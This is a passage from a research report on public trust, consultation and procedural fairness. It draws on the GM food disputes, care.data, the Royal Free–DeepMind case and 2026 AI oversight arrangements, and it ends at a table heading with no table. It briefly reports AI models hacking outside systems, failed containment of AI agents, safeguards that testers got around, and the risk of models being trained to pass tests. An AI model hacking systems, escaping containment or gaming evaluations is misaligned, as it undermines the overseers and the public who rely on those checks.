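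Retailers withdrew the genetically modified tomato paste in 1999, when opposition to GM food was high across Europe, even though the paste had been clearly labelled. An AI company that pays for all its training data could similarly be hurt by the reputation of companies that don't.

The soybeans also arrived at a bad time. In March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government announced that BSE, or "mad cow disease", had probably spread to humans. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) calls this a turning point in how people in Britain saw science policy. In 2000 a House of Lords committee described a "crisis of trust" in the government's handling of science and recommended more openness.

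BSE damaged the reputation of the officials who were now vouching for GM food, though it had nothing to do with genetic modification. In *Trust and Food Biotechnology*, the philosopher Meijboom points out that shoppers can't test food for long-term risks themselves. They have to rely on researchers, manufacturers, shops and government agencies, so a failure by any one of them gives shoppers a reason to doubt the others. He also doubts that more information solves the problem, because people take a biotechnology company's frank account of the risks as a sign of honesty if they trust the company and as proof that the product is dangerous if they don't.

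### The halt on approvals

After October 1998 the European Union approved no new GM products for more than five years, though no law required this. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labeling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and approved a GM sweet corn in May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

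The 2003 rules gave shoppers the labels that exporters had denied them in 1996. Opposition did not fade enough afterwards for farmers to plant the crops widely, which suggests that the lack of labels was not the main objection. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the cultivation of GM crops it had approved, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, a maize planted mostly in Spain.

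Public concern about GM food seems to have weakened more than the rules have. In the early 2010s, 61% of people in a European Commission survey said it made them uneasy. In a 2019 survey, 27% counted it among their main worries about food. The questions differ, so the real decline must be smaller than it looks. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to lighter rules for many gene-edited plants, which contain no genes from unrelated species. The dispute began in 1996 and had shaped European farming for a generation by then. Most people who now buy the food had probably forgotten how it started.

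### GM Nation

In 2003 the British government consulted the public before deciding whether to allow commercial planting of GM crops. It had been testing the crops on farms since 1998, and campaigners had attacked the fields. An advisory commission had recommended a national debate before any decision, and the minister responsible, Margaret Beckett, promised to listen.

Rowe and his colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, describe how it worked. The organizers held nine workshops in November 2002, eight of them with people who had taken no part in the controversy, so that ordinary citizens could help choose the questions. The main debate, called GM Nation?, ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. About 20,000 people attended more than 600 open meetings, and the organizers received 36,553 completed questionnaires. They also recruited 77 members of the public for ten closed groups that met twice,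 two weeks apart, as a check on the views of people who had chosen to attend.

On paper, this was a good procedure by Leventhal's criteria, especially representation. But the organizers' report described a mood that ran "through suspicion and skepticism, to hostility and rejection", according to Enviweb's *British Public Says 'No' to GMO Crops*. The organizers also found that people became more skeptical the more they learned.

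Both findings are weaker than they sound. The people who filled in the questionnaires were volunteers, like those who replied to Britain's copyright consultation. To check their answers, the evaluators put the same questions to a representative sample of 1,363 people immediately after the debate. *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) concludes that the volunteers did not fully represent the public, much of which was ambivalent about GM crops. In the representative survey, which Ipsos' *GM Food* reports in full, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. As for learning, only the 77 people in the closed groups answered the questionnaire twice, and what they learned in between depended partly on which newspapers they read.

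Opposition among the general public fell that year, from 56% in February to 46% in June and 36% after the debate. Support did not rise, so people who had opposed GM food became undecided. The debate had been running for only two to three weeks at the time of the June poll, so it probably explains little of the drop before then, and it may not have caused the later drop.

The survey is more useful as evidence of whom people blamed, because it repeated some questions from July 2002. The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with each statement.

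| Statement | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations separate from industry are needed to regulate GM food | 65% | 80% |
| Organizations separate from government are needed to regulate GM food | 59% | 79% |
| I feel confident that the government adequately regulates GM food | 20% | 19% |
| I would like to be personally consulted about GM food policy | 27% | 45% |

By 2003 people wanted regulators to be independent of the government about as much as of the industry. The share who disagreed that the government regulated GM food adequately rose from 41% to 55%. So people distrusted the government as well as Monsanto, and a large public consultation had not reduced that distrust. Being consulted, or hearing that others had been, may even have made people want more consultation.

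GM Nation may not have caused the increase, though. Only 296 people answered these questions in 2002, so each of the earlier figures could be off by about six points. The 2003 survey also coincided with a bitter dispute over whether the government had exaggerated the case for invading Iraq, which could have made people doubt ministers on any subject. People who had lost confidence in the government were apparently still open to a new body. In 2003, 84% wanted the Food Standards Agency, which Britain had created after BSE to be independent of ministers, to be involved in decisions on GM food, compared with 62% for the national government.

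In *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006) found important flaws in the debate's design and execution, which they attributed to a tight budget and schedule, political pressure and a lack of expertise. People who saw those flaws had some reason to think that officials weren't taking the debate seriously.

In March 2004 the government accepted one GM maize for cattle feed, with conditions, and rejected GM beet and oilseed rape. It relied mainly on the farm trials, in which the beet and rape had been worse for wildlife than ordinary crops and the maize had been better. Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned it because of the conditions. Opponents got most of what they wanted, but the trials influenced the decisions more than the meetings did, so even someone who had attended a meeting could reasonably wonder whether it had made a difference.

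### Swiss field trials

Swiss voters had a more direct say. In November 2005 they approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops, by 56% to 44%. Parliament has extended it several times, and it is still in force. The moratorium allowed research, however, and in 2008 scientists planted GM wheat in outdoor trials. A voter who thought she had kept GM plants out of Swiss fields might have seen the trials as a way around her vote.

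Siegrist, Connor and Keller (2012), in *Trust, Confidence, Procedural Fairness, Outcome Fairness, Moral Conviction*, examined what predicted acceptance of the trials of genetically modified crops. Trust concerning health, the economy and the environment predicted acceptance, as did trust in the honesty of industry and scientists and confidence in the competence of the people in charge. Outcome fairness, procedural fairness and moral conviction each still predicted acceptance after adjustment for these factors. Procedural fairness is therefore distinct from trust and from liking the result, although its statistically significant link to acceptance may be small.

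They also found that procedural fairness appeared to matter more to people with strong moral convictions about GM technology. Four years earlier, Earle and Siegrist had found the opposite, that a fair procedure had no effect on issues of great moral importance to people. The results conflict even though the important issue in the Swiss half of the earlier experiment was also GM food.

The most likely explanation is the difference in method. Earle and Siegrist varied the procedure that people read about, while the 2012 survey measured how fair people thought a real procedure was. People with strong convictions may be especially likely to judge a process by its result. Their ratings of fairness and acceptance would then rise and fall together, even if no change in the procedure could alter either. If so, the survey gives a regulator little reason to expect that better hearings would win over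 committed opponents. But the trials followed a vote, and some people may have felt that scientists were evading it. The survey could therefore also reflect a real grievance about process that an invented story doesn't produce.

Two experiments on pesticides, reported by Zeitlin, van der Duin and colleagues in *Governance Reforms and Public Acceptance of Regulatory Decisions*, found that procedure mattered much more. In June 2020, 9,022 adults in six EU countries rated different procedures for approving pesticides, which varied in features such as the evidence officials use and how they monitor a product after approving it. Respondents then said whether farmers should be allowed to use glyphosate, a controversial weedkiller. Finally, they saw one of the procedures they had rated highest and said whether they would accept a decision opposite to their own preference if officials had used that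 procedure.

People who supported the procedure they were shown had 2.1 times the odds of accepting the decision as people who didn't. If 30% of those who didn't support the procedure accepted the decision, about 47% of those who did would. This difference is far larger than the average gain of about 4 points on a 100-point scale in the Swedish experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues.

But the researchers did not randomly decide who would see a procedure they supported. Everyone saw one of their favorites, so the people who did not support it were those who disliked every procedure on offer. Many of them probably distrust EU regulation altogether and would reject an unwelcome decision however officials made it. A better test would show a random half of the respondents the procedure they had rated lowest. This objection applies less to the comparison between opponents and supporters of glyphosate.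 The odds that opponents would accept an approval were only about a fifth of the odds that supporters would accept a ban. People who think a product is dangerous are evidently less willing to accept its approval than its supporters are to accept a ban, and there is no obvious reason why AI should be different.

### Absolute opponents

Some opponents of GM food say that nothing could change their minds. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin) reports a representative American survey in which 64% opposed GM food, and 71% of those opponents agreed that the authorities should prohibit it whatever the risks and benefits. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reports a later survey of 1,599 people, in which 93% of opponents in France, 87% in Germany and 81% in the United States took this absolute position.

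If the absolute opponents mean what they say, a better process would make almost no difference to them, since no evidence it produced could matter. The economist Alvin Roth quotes some of the questions in *Repugnance and consequence-insensitivity* (2025). One asked whether allowing a smaller amount of the practice is as wrong as allowing twice that amount, and another asked whether the practice would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved of it. The absolute opponents were more likely than other opponents to say yes. They were also less willing to eat GM food and more willing to campaign against it.

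Royzman and colleagues (2019) doubt that many people are absolutely opposed to genetically modified (GM) food. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* reports five studies in which most of the supposed absolutists either misunderstood the key question or could not give a valid answer to it. Once the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who couldn't answer it, absolute opposition fell to almost nothing. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

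A person who is sure that GM food causes cancer may refuse to suppose that it has great benefits and hardly any risks, and tick "prohibit" with the harmful food in mind. The 2025 survey does not rule this out, because its main question is the one that Royzman and colleagues criticized. It does show that people who tick "prohibit" are the more committed opponents, however they understand the question.

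This matters for procedure because opponents who care about consequences can, in principle, respond to a trustworthy safety test. But Royzman and colleagues only asked people to imagine that the food was safe. In a real dispute, somebody has to convince them that it is, and that depends on whom they believe. Some people who want a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans may likewise reject the technology on principle, while others may just not believe that anyone will ever show it to be safe.

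Labels are one of the few remedies that researchers have tested. In an experiment reported in *Transparency in the food aisle* (Dixon, McComas and colleagues, 2016), 450 Americans read a made-up news story about a company deciding whether to label its GM food. Those who read that the company had listened to the public before deciding thought the decision more legitimate and supported it more, whether or not the company chose to label.

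Vermont is the only American state to have put a compulsory GM food labeling law into effect, in July 2016. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Kolodinsky and Lusk used more than 7,800 observations to compare opposition to GM food in Vermont and the rest of the country before and after the law. They estimate that labeling reduced opposition by 19%. Manufacturers who had warned that labels would frighten shoppers seem to have been wrong, perhaps because people fear an ingredient less when they know they can avoid it. But Vermont is one small state, and a campaign for labels may have raised opposition there temporarily, in which case it would have fallen anyway. Europe's labels had no obvious effect of this kind, possibly because by 2004 most European shops no longer stocked GM food for people to get used to.

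### care.data

Family doctors in England hold the most complete records of people's health, and these records cover nearly everyone. A plan called care.data was meant to copy them to a central body and link them with hospital records, for use in research and planning. A 2012 law allowed the central body to collect the data without patients' consent, though officials agreed to let patients opt out.

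In January 2014 the National Health Service (NHS) sent a leaflet about its care.data program to all of England's households, about 26 million. The leaflet did not name the program or include an opt-out form, so people who objected had to contact their doctor. In a poll for the BBC that February, only 29% of adults remembered receiving it. Newspapers then reported that an earlier NHS body had released hospital records covering 47 million patients to a society of actuaries, which used them to study insurance prices. Doctors' organizations called for a delay, and on 18 February the NHS paused the program for six months.

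The program never resumed after the pause. Officials planned trials in a few areas but kept postponing them. In 2015 they admitted that they had not acted on about 700,000 patients' objections, because doing so might also have stopped those patients from receiving things like invitations to cancer screening. In July 2016 the government closed the program after a review by Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, whose job is to speak for patients on the use of their data.

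People objected that officials had barely told them about the plan, that opting out was awkward, and that companies might get the data. Few objected to medical research itself. The complaint about companies is partly about results, since a patient could fear a higher insurance premium. The others would remain even if the research had gone well, and the ignored objections are a plain failure of correctability. By 2016 more than a million people had opted out, about 2% of patients. As with data centers, a small minority who acted had more influence than the majority who did nothing. Their case was helped by family doctors, who shared many of the complaints and whose cooperation the program needed. In June 2014 the British Medical Association voted that patients' data should be used only if they opted in.

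Trust in the health service as a whole does not seem to have fallen. In yearly polls before, during and after the dispute, about nine in ten British adults said they trusted doctors to tell the truth. In the British Social Attitudes survey, satisfaction with the NHS rose from 60% in 2013 to 65% in 2014. Neither question was about data, so people may well have trusted their doctor but distrusted the officials who wanted their records. That distrust lasted. In 2021 the NHS announced a similar collection of family doctors' records with a few weeks' notice, and more than a million people opted out of data sharing in a single month. The NHS postponed that program too.

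The rules had improved in the meantime. A 2014 law restricted the release of health data to purposes that benefit health care, a national opt-out replaced the confusing earlier one in 2018, and Parliament gave the National Data Guardian legal powers that same year. These changes did not prevent the rush to opt out in 2021, perhaps because officials had again given people little time to learn about the plan.

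### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The second dispute over health records involved an AI company directly. On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs London hospitals, agreed to let DeepMind, Google's AI company, process about 1.6 million partial patient records. The records identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. DeepMind was testing Streams, an app that warns doctors and nurses when a patient may have acute kidney injury. The public learned the scale of the transfer in April 2016, when New Scientist published details of the agreement. The records covered much more than kidney health, including HIV status, abortions and drug overdoses.

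The hospital argued that patients had given implied consent because the app was meant for their care. Patients expect a hospital to show their blood tests to a specialist without asking, but most of the 1.6 million people had no kidney injury, and DeepMind used their records to test software. On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in Britain, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law, partly because it had not adequately told patients how it would use their data. The hospital failed to comply on at least four points, according to HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017).

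According to Wired-GOV's *Royal Free* (2017), the regulator asked the Royal Free to sign a commitment to change its practices. It did not fine the hospital or order it to stop using Streams. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, objected to how the hospital had gone about using patient data, but did not dispute that this use could be valuable.

IAPP's *UK ICO rules NHS AI deal violates data protection law* reports that a separate review found DeepMind had not broken the law, because it was only processing data on the hospital's behalf. Much of the criticism nevertheless concerned Google, and it revived in November 2018, when Google announced that it would take over the team behind Streams. DeepMind had assured patients that it would never connect their data with Google's products. Critics thought the takeover broke this promise, but DeepMind insisted that it still held.

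There is no sign that the public blamed the regulator in the Royal Free dispute, though there seems to be no poll on the question. The regulator had not approved the deal in advance, and it publicly criticized a public hospital. In the GM dispute, the government that vouched for the food had also vouched for beef. The comparison suggests that a regulator keeps its reputation more easily when it exposes a wrong than when it has already given its approval. Two cases can't establish that, especially since the GM dispute affected what everyone ate, while the Royal Free dispute mainly interested people who follow technology news.

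### Consent for health records and for training data

Patients' complaints were closer to being purely about process than those of authors whose books companies used to train AI, because no patient lost income. Patients' complaints are a better guide to how people may react when companies train models on personal posts and photographs, since people usually complain there too that nobody asked them. In both cases, people shared something for one purpose and an organization used it for another. The comparison is weaker for text that people published for everyone to read, because patients tell doctors things in confidence.

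The opt-out in care.data had much the same weakness as the one Meta offered Europeans in 2025, because most adults did not remember the leaflet telling them they could opt out. The 98% of patients who did not opt out therefore included people who approved, people who didn't care and people who had never heard of the program. An AI company that treats a small number of opt-outs as evidence of support makes the same mistake as an official who took the 98% for support.

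Patients also found it hard to get a remedy from the courts. A former Royal Free patient sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people, but the Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024. The judges held that the patients' circumstances varied too much to treat them as a single group that had suffered the same wrong. Authors whose pirated books Anthropic had kept could agree on about $3,000 per title, but it is much harder to value one person's forum comments or to show that she expected them to stay private. People with that kind of grievance may only be able to take it to politicians or pollsters.

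Officials were able to cancel care.data before they had collected the family doctors' records, so pausing after complaints began was enough to protect most English patients. An AI company can leave a person's posts out of its next model, but it has no reliable way to remove what an existing model has learned from them. A pause after complaints began would come too late for people whose posts it had already used.

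## Does distrust of AI companies spread to the bodies that oversee them?

Distrust of AI companies probably spreads to an overseer when people think the overseer depends on the companies or has helped them. Otherwise, distrust of the companies gives people a reason to want an overseer. Nobody seems to have published a study of public trust in an AI safety institute, so the evidence comes from polls about who should regulate AI and from reactions to American oversight in 2026. Critics of that oversight object mainly to the government's own secrecy and record, so their distrust could have arisen without any distrust of the companies.

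### What overseers need from people

Safety institutions need to hear from people who know things their own staff don't. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Some people inside the company evidently saw the danger long before the public did.

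LawAI, a legal research institute, advised California to protect people who disclose risks to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law, and to set up a clear reporting process or hotline. After a series of failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold, a director at LawAI, said companies' voluntary reports had proven insufficient and called for compulsory incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents, and the European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches among them, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Even when reporting is compulsory, someone inside the company has to notice a breach and decide it is serious.

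Overseers need other kinds of help too. The table gives my best guess at how distrust of an AI company would affect each one.

| What the overseer needs | Who can provide it | Probable effect of distrusting an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of incidents and ignored warnings | Employees, outside researchers, users | More reports, if the overseer seems independent |
| Expert staff and witnesses | Mostly people who have worked at AI companies | More volunteers, though the public may doubt their loyalties |
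| Honest answers to consultations | Artists, workers, other businesses, ordinary citizens | More answers, unless people think officials have already decided |
| Obedience to rules | AI companies | Little, because companies care more about penalties and customers |
| Patience when officials hold back a useful model | Users and business customers | More patience, if people believe the officials' reasons |

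The British consultation on copyright supports the guess about consultations, since creators who thought AI companies had wronged them replied in large numbers.

Whether an employee reports a problem to an overseer may depend more on her opinion of the overseer than of her employer. An engineer who trusts her company will probably take a concern to her manager. One who distrusts it has more reason to go to the overseer, but if she thinks its staff are friendly with her bosses, she may worry that they will pass on her name. She is likely to report the problem to the overseer only if her distrust of the company doesn't extend to it.

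### Transfer or substitution?

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) describes two ways in which trust in institutions could affect opinions of AI. In the stewardship pathway, a form of trust transfer, people welcome AI because they trust institutions to govern it responsibly. In the substitution pathway, people welcome AI because they distrust officials or other human gatekeepers and hope that machines will do better. The paper cites Molina and Sundar (2024), who found that distrust in humans can increase trust in AI that moderates online content.

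Similar reasoning applies to overseers, although Flanders and Nungsari don't discuss them this way. Distrust that spreads from a company to its regulator would be a kind of transfer, and turning to the regulator because of distrust in the company would be a kind of substitution.

Flanders and Nungsari analyzed provisional World Values Survey data on whether 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories thought AI was good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favorable answer. Confidence in institutions helped predict answers only in some of the eleven groups the researchers formed based on people's values. They say their data can't show what explains either link, because the survey didn't ask whether people wanted AI to replace a particular institution.

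Polls that question people only once also have trouble showing whether distrust of AI companies spreads to the bodies that oversee them. Bullock and colleagues found that Americans who trusted governments tended to trust AI companies too. Trust in one may have spread to the other, but the same pattern would appear if some people are simply more trusting than others.

The two reactions could also cancel each other out. Suppose a company is found to have hidden a dangerous incident, and average trust in its regulator was 50 out of 100 beforehand. Half the public thinks officials knew about the incident, and its trust in the regulator falls to 40. The other half is glad that somebody is watching the company, and its trust rises to 60. The average is still 50, so a poll would show no change even though everyone's trust had changed. Researchers could detect this by asking people whether they thought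 the regulator knew.

For distrust to spread, people also need a reason to connect the regulator with the company, and it isn't hard to find one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, gets early versions of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI by agreement, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A company that provides access by agreement may be able to withdraw it, so a skeptic could wonder whether the testers soften their criticism to keep it. Testers also need skills that people mostly learn at AI companies, and some may hope to return to jobs there.

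### Whom people trust to regulate AI

When Navigator Research asked Americans in October 2026 to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts outside government and the AI industry. A new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration was the choice of 33%. AI companies and an international organization were each picked by 21%, and 17% trusted none of the options.

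Distrust of AI companies evidently hasn't made most Americans give up on oversight, but many seem to want an overseer that is independent of both the companies and the government, as people in Britain did in the 2003 survey on GM food. The figure for a federal agency is low, even though most voters in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan one. The questions differ, and Navigator limited people to three choices, but some voters probably support an agency they wouldn't much trust.

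"Independent experts" also have an unfair advantage in a poll because they have no name, budget or history of mistakes, so respondents could imagine whichever experts they liked. A better question would describe a real organization, including who funds it and how it gets access to models.

The international figures are harder to interpret. In 2025 Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The gap could reflect distrust spreading from AI companies to their governments, since nearly all the leading companies are in the United States and China. However, nine of the 25 countries belong to the EU, so many people were rating their own authorities, and opinions of American and Chinese foreign policy probably affected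 the answers as well.

Only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore had the highest share, 81%. Yet Stanford HAI also reports that 41% of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, compared with 27% who thought it would go too far. Americans may distrust Washington on most subjects, so the 31% may have little to do with AI. People gave these answers before the government began reviewing AI models in the summer of 2026.

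### The secret testing framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of the most advanced AI models. Officials could examine a model for national security risks for up to a month before its release, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them until July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26, and officials allowed a broad launch in July.

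*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from FAI, a think tank on the right, makes much the same argument. If they are correct, OpenAI had a strong reason to comply whether or not it thought the government was fair. Tyler's model of why people obey probably explains little about how AI companies behave.

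The three weeks without Fable would have been a good time to measure the public's patience, but there seems to be no poll of how the model's users felt about losing it or whether they believed the government's reasons.

In early August the largest AI companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a framework for the reviews, but the public could not see it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). A month later officials still had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The legal scholar Heath (2026) had already objected, in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, that the June order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking, in which an American agency usually publishes a draft and invites public comment. The framework fails Leventhal's criterion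 of representation, and people who don't know the rules can hardly ask officials to correct a mistake.

On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for documents. Eight days later the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation released its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which urged Trump to publish the framework. The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

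Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the withheld records. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another is a seven-page draft executive order, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 are emails and a letter telling AI labs which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release.

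The government says it keeps the records confidential because disclosure could gravely damage national security, the lists of partners come from companies' confidential customer lists, and some records contain legal advice and internal deliberation. Some of this is persuasive. A company that knew exactly how officials test a model could train its model to pass. Criminals might target a business they knew had early access to a model with strong hacking skills. Most of the withheld records name such partners, so the case for secrecy is probably strongest for those records.

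The case for secrecy is weaker for the framework's basic rules. Officials could presumably say which models they review, how long a review can take and how a company can appeal without describing any test. They maintain that they can't separate out any part of the records for release, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether they are right. Abiri argues that a decision will seem arbitrary to people who can't learn the reasons for it, even when it is accurate. He thinks that publishing the general principles can be enough where officials can't explain each case.

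Protect Democracy criticizes the government, not the AI companies. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that Americans shouldn't trust the administration blindly because it has used its regulatory power to play companies off against one another and has retaliated against those that limited the use of their technology. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other.

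In this case, some critics worry that the regulator is too hostile to one of the companies. This is almost the opposite of spillover, in which people distrust a regulator because it seems too close to the companies. In 2026 the government was also fighting in court to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". An Anthropic employee with a safety concern might well hesitate to report it to officials who could use the report against the company for other reasons.

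These critics are well informed, but most Americans have probably never heard of the framework, so it may have little effect on public trust for now. That could change if a model that officials had cleared did serious harm. In the dispute over GM food, people distrusted a government that had vouched for the product. A secret review would also make it easy to suspect that officials had known about the danger.

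### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). According to Basu, Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start".

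The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December after meeting the government's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

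Outside auditors will work for the companies they audit, so they may not be the independent experts that Navigator's respondents preferred. There is good evidence that this arrangement can distort the results. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported only 7% of plants as exceeding the limit on particulates, when 59% actually did. The researchers then assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard.

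AI auditors may do better, since they will have reputations to protect and journalists will follow their work closely. But people will still have good reason to suspect them of favoring their clients. If the public learns that an auditor missed something serious, distrust of the company could easily spread to auditors in general, including those with no financial ties to AI companies.

Companies can also abandon voluntary promises. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Defenders of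 that decision can argue that pausing alone would only hand the lead to less careful competitors.

The statement is evidence of informed distrust. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. Part of the complaint is about process, because Anthropic made a commitment and then changed it. The rest is about danger and would presumably remain if Anthropic had never promised anything.

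The signers' views of overseers are less clear. Safety researchers who distrust Anthropic often want stronger regulation, which would be substitution. But other signers want AI to develop faster, and some of them may dislike Anthropic because it supports regulation. A survey of the signers could settle this fairly cheaply, although people who sign statements are not typical of AI experts, let alone the public.

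### The British institute

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of DSIT, which also ran the copyright consultation. Taxpayers fund it, so unlike a hired auditor, it doesn't depend on AI companies for money. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release, and companies give it early access voluntarily.

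Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but doesn't approve them. If one causes harm, critics can say that the institute missed the danger, but not that it let the company go ahead. Its researchers can also publish unwelcome findings. In a December 2025 report on trends in frontier AI, they wrote that they had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute's position is a little like that of the data protection regulator in the Royal Free dispute. By contrast, American officials who clear a model for release will share the blame if it does harm.

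The British institute has other connections that could make people suspicious. Several of its leaders have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which is probably unavoidable if the government wants people who understand frontier models. DSIT is also responsible for helping the AI industry grow. The government announced the institute's new name on the same day as an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Most people in Parker's poll worried that the government would favor the technology sector over the public, and people with that worry might see little difference between the institute and the rest of DSIT.

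The institute's access to models may also depend on the US government. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the secret American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American officials could block British testers' access to a model without explaining why.

Probably few people in Britain have heard of the institute, and there seems to be no poll on whether they trust it. A pollster could describe it accurately to a random half of respondents and describe to the other half a body that is identical except that the companies fund it. The difference in trust would show how much the source of the money matters. Similar comparisons that varied who grants access or where the staff came from would show which connection worries people most.

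### Photographers who stopped uploading

Researchers know more about how people act toward a platform that gives away their work than about how they act toward regulators. In 2020 Unsplash, a website where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free, released 25,000 photos that companies could use to train commercial AI. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (2024) compares photographers whose work was included with others on the site. Those whose work was included left Unsplash at a higher rate than usual, and the ones who stayed uploaded far fewer photos.

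The set covered roughly 5% of contributors, and over three years its release reduced uploads to the whole site by 2%. If those contributors had previously been as active as the average contributor, they must have cut their uploads by about 40%. The cut was smaller if they had been more active than average. The variety of the photos in the set also fell by 4%.

In *The economics of copyright and AI*, a report for the European Parliament, Peukert (2025) attributes this kind of reaction to incentives. Creators compare the cost of making something with what they expect to gain, so they make less when AI reduces the gain. He recommends a compulsory license, under which a regulator would set the fee and creators could not refuse. If he is right, the photographers' complaint was mostly about the result, and payment would bring many of them back.

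A sense of unfair treatment could have had the same effect. Contributors had agreed to free use of their photos, even commercially, so Unsplash probably did nothing illegal, but some may have felt that they had not agreed to AI training. However, professional and successful photographers reacted more strongly than amateurs, which fits Peukert's explanation because they had more income to lose. A website could separate the two explanations by randomly varying whether it asks photographers for permission and whether it pays them, then comparing their uploads.

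The study provides little evidence about cooperation with regulators, because the photographers withdrew from the website that had released their work. Patients in England who opted out of care.data also withheld their records from the body they blamed, the health service. British authors, who blamed AI companies, answered the government's consultation in large numbers. In all three cases, people stopped helping the party they blamed, if they stopped helping anyone. This gives some reason to expect people with a grievance against an AI company to keep helping its regulator, unless they also blame the regulator.

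The comparison is limited because the actions differ in effort and risk. A photographer can just stop uploading, while an engineer who reports her employer may lose her job. So a regulator can't use the photographers' behavior to predict how many engineers will call its hotline.

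## Can a fairer process win back trust?

A fairer process can win back some trust, but the people who most need convincing are the least likely to believe the process was fair. To answer complaints about how AI was built, companies and governments could consult people, pay them, publish more or let outsiders check their work. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from fields other than AI.

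### Being heard

Consultation should help if, as Lind and Tyler argued, people take being ignored as an insult. Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2017), in *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, tested whether politicians who listen get credit for it from people who dislike the decision. In the winter of 2010–2011 they asked 975 Swedish adults to imagine that politicians were about to let more foreigners stay permanently in Sweden. Participants gave their opinion of the plan and guessed what most citizens thought. The researchers then randomly told them that politicians had either gone ahead with the plan or dropped it. Some read that there had been little public debate, others that there had been a wide debate which politicians said they had followed closely, and the rest that politicians had also explained their reasons.

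Participants then rated three reactions from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points each feature added after the researchers adjusted for the others.

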